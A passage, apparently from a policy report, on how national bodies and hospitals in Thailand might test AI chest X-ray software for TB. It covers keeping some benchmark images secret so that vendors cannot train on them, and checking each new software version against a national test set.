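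Other shared tests exist. WHO approved six TB products in 2025 after FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva, tested them on an independent platform (EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025)). Researchers in Vietnam built a public library of X-rays from community screening in Ho Chi Minh City to compare two versions of one product (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*). Any office can easily use public images, but developers can also train on them, which would make later results look too good. A national body should therefore keep some images secret and replace them from time to time. Thailand would need to collect more images to do this, since it drew its 1,012 from a pool of only 1,100.

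A national test set is probably most useful for checking updates. If every vendor had to submit each new version before release, the national body could publish how its scores changed and suggest a provisional threshold. Offices would then need local tests mainly to confirm that threshold.

Local checks remain necessary because one approval can cover many different sites. The Nation's *Siriraj's AI reads chest X-rays with 95% accuracy, used in 500,000 cases* reports that Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok has shared its X-ray software, which the Royal College certified, with more than 145 hospitals. If the X-ray machine at one hospital starts producing darker images, the national result will not change, and staff can detect the problem only from that hospital's own figures.
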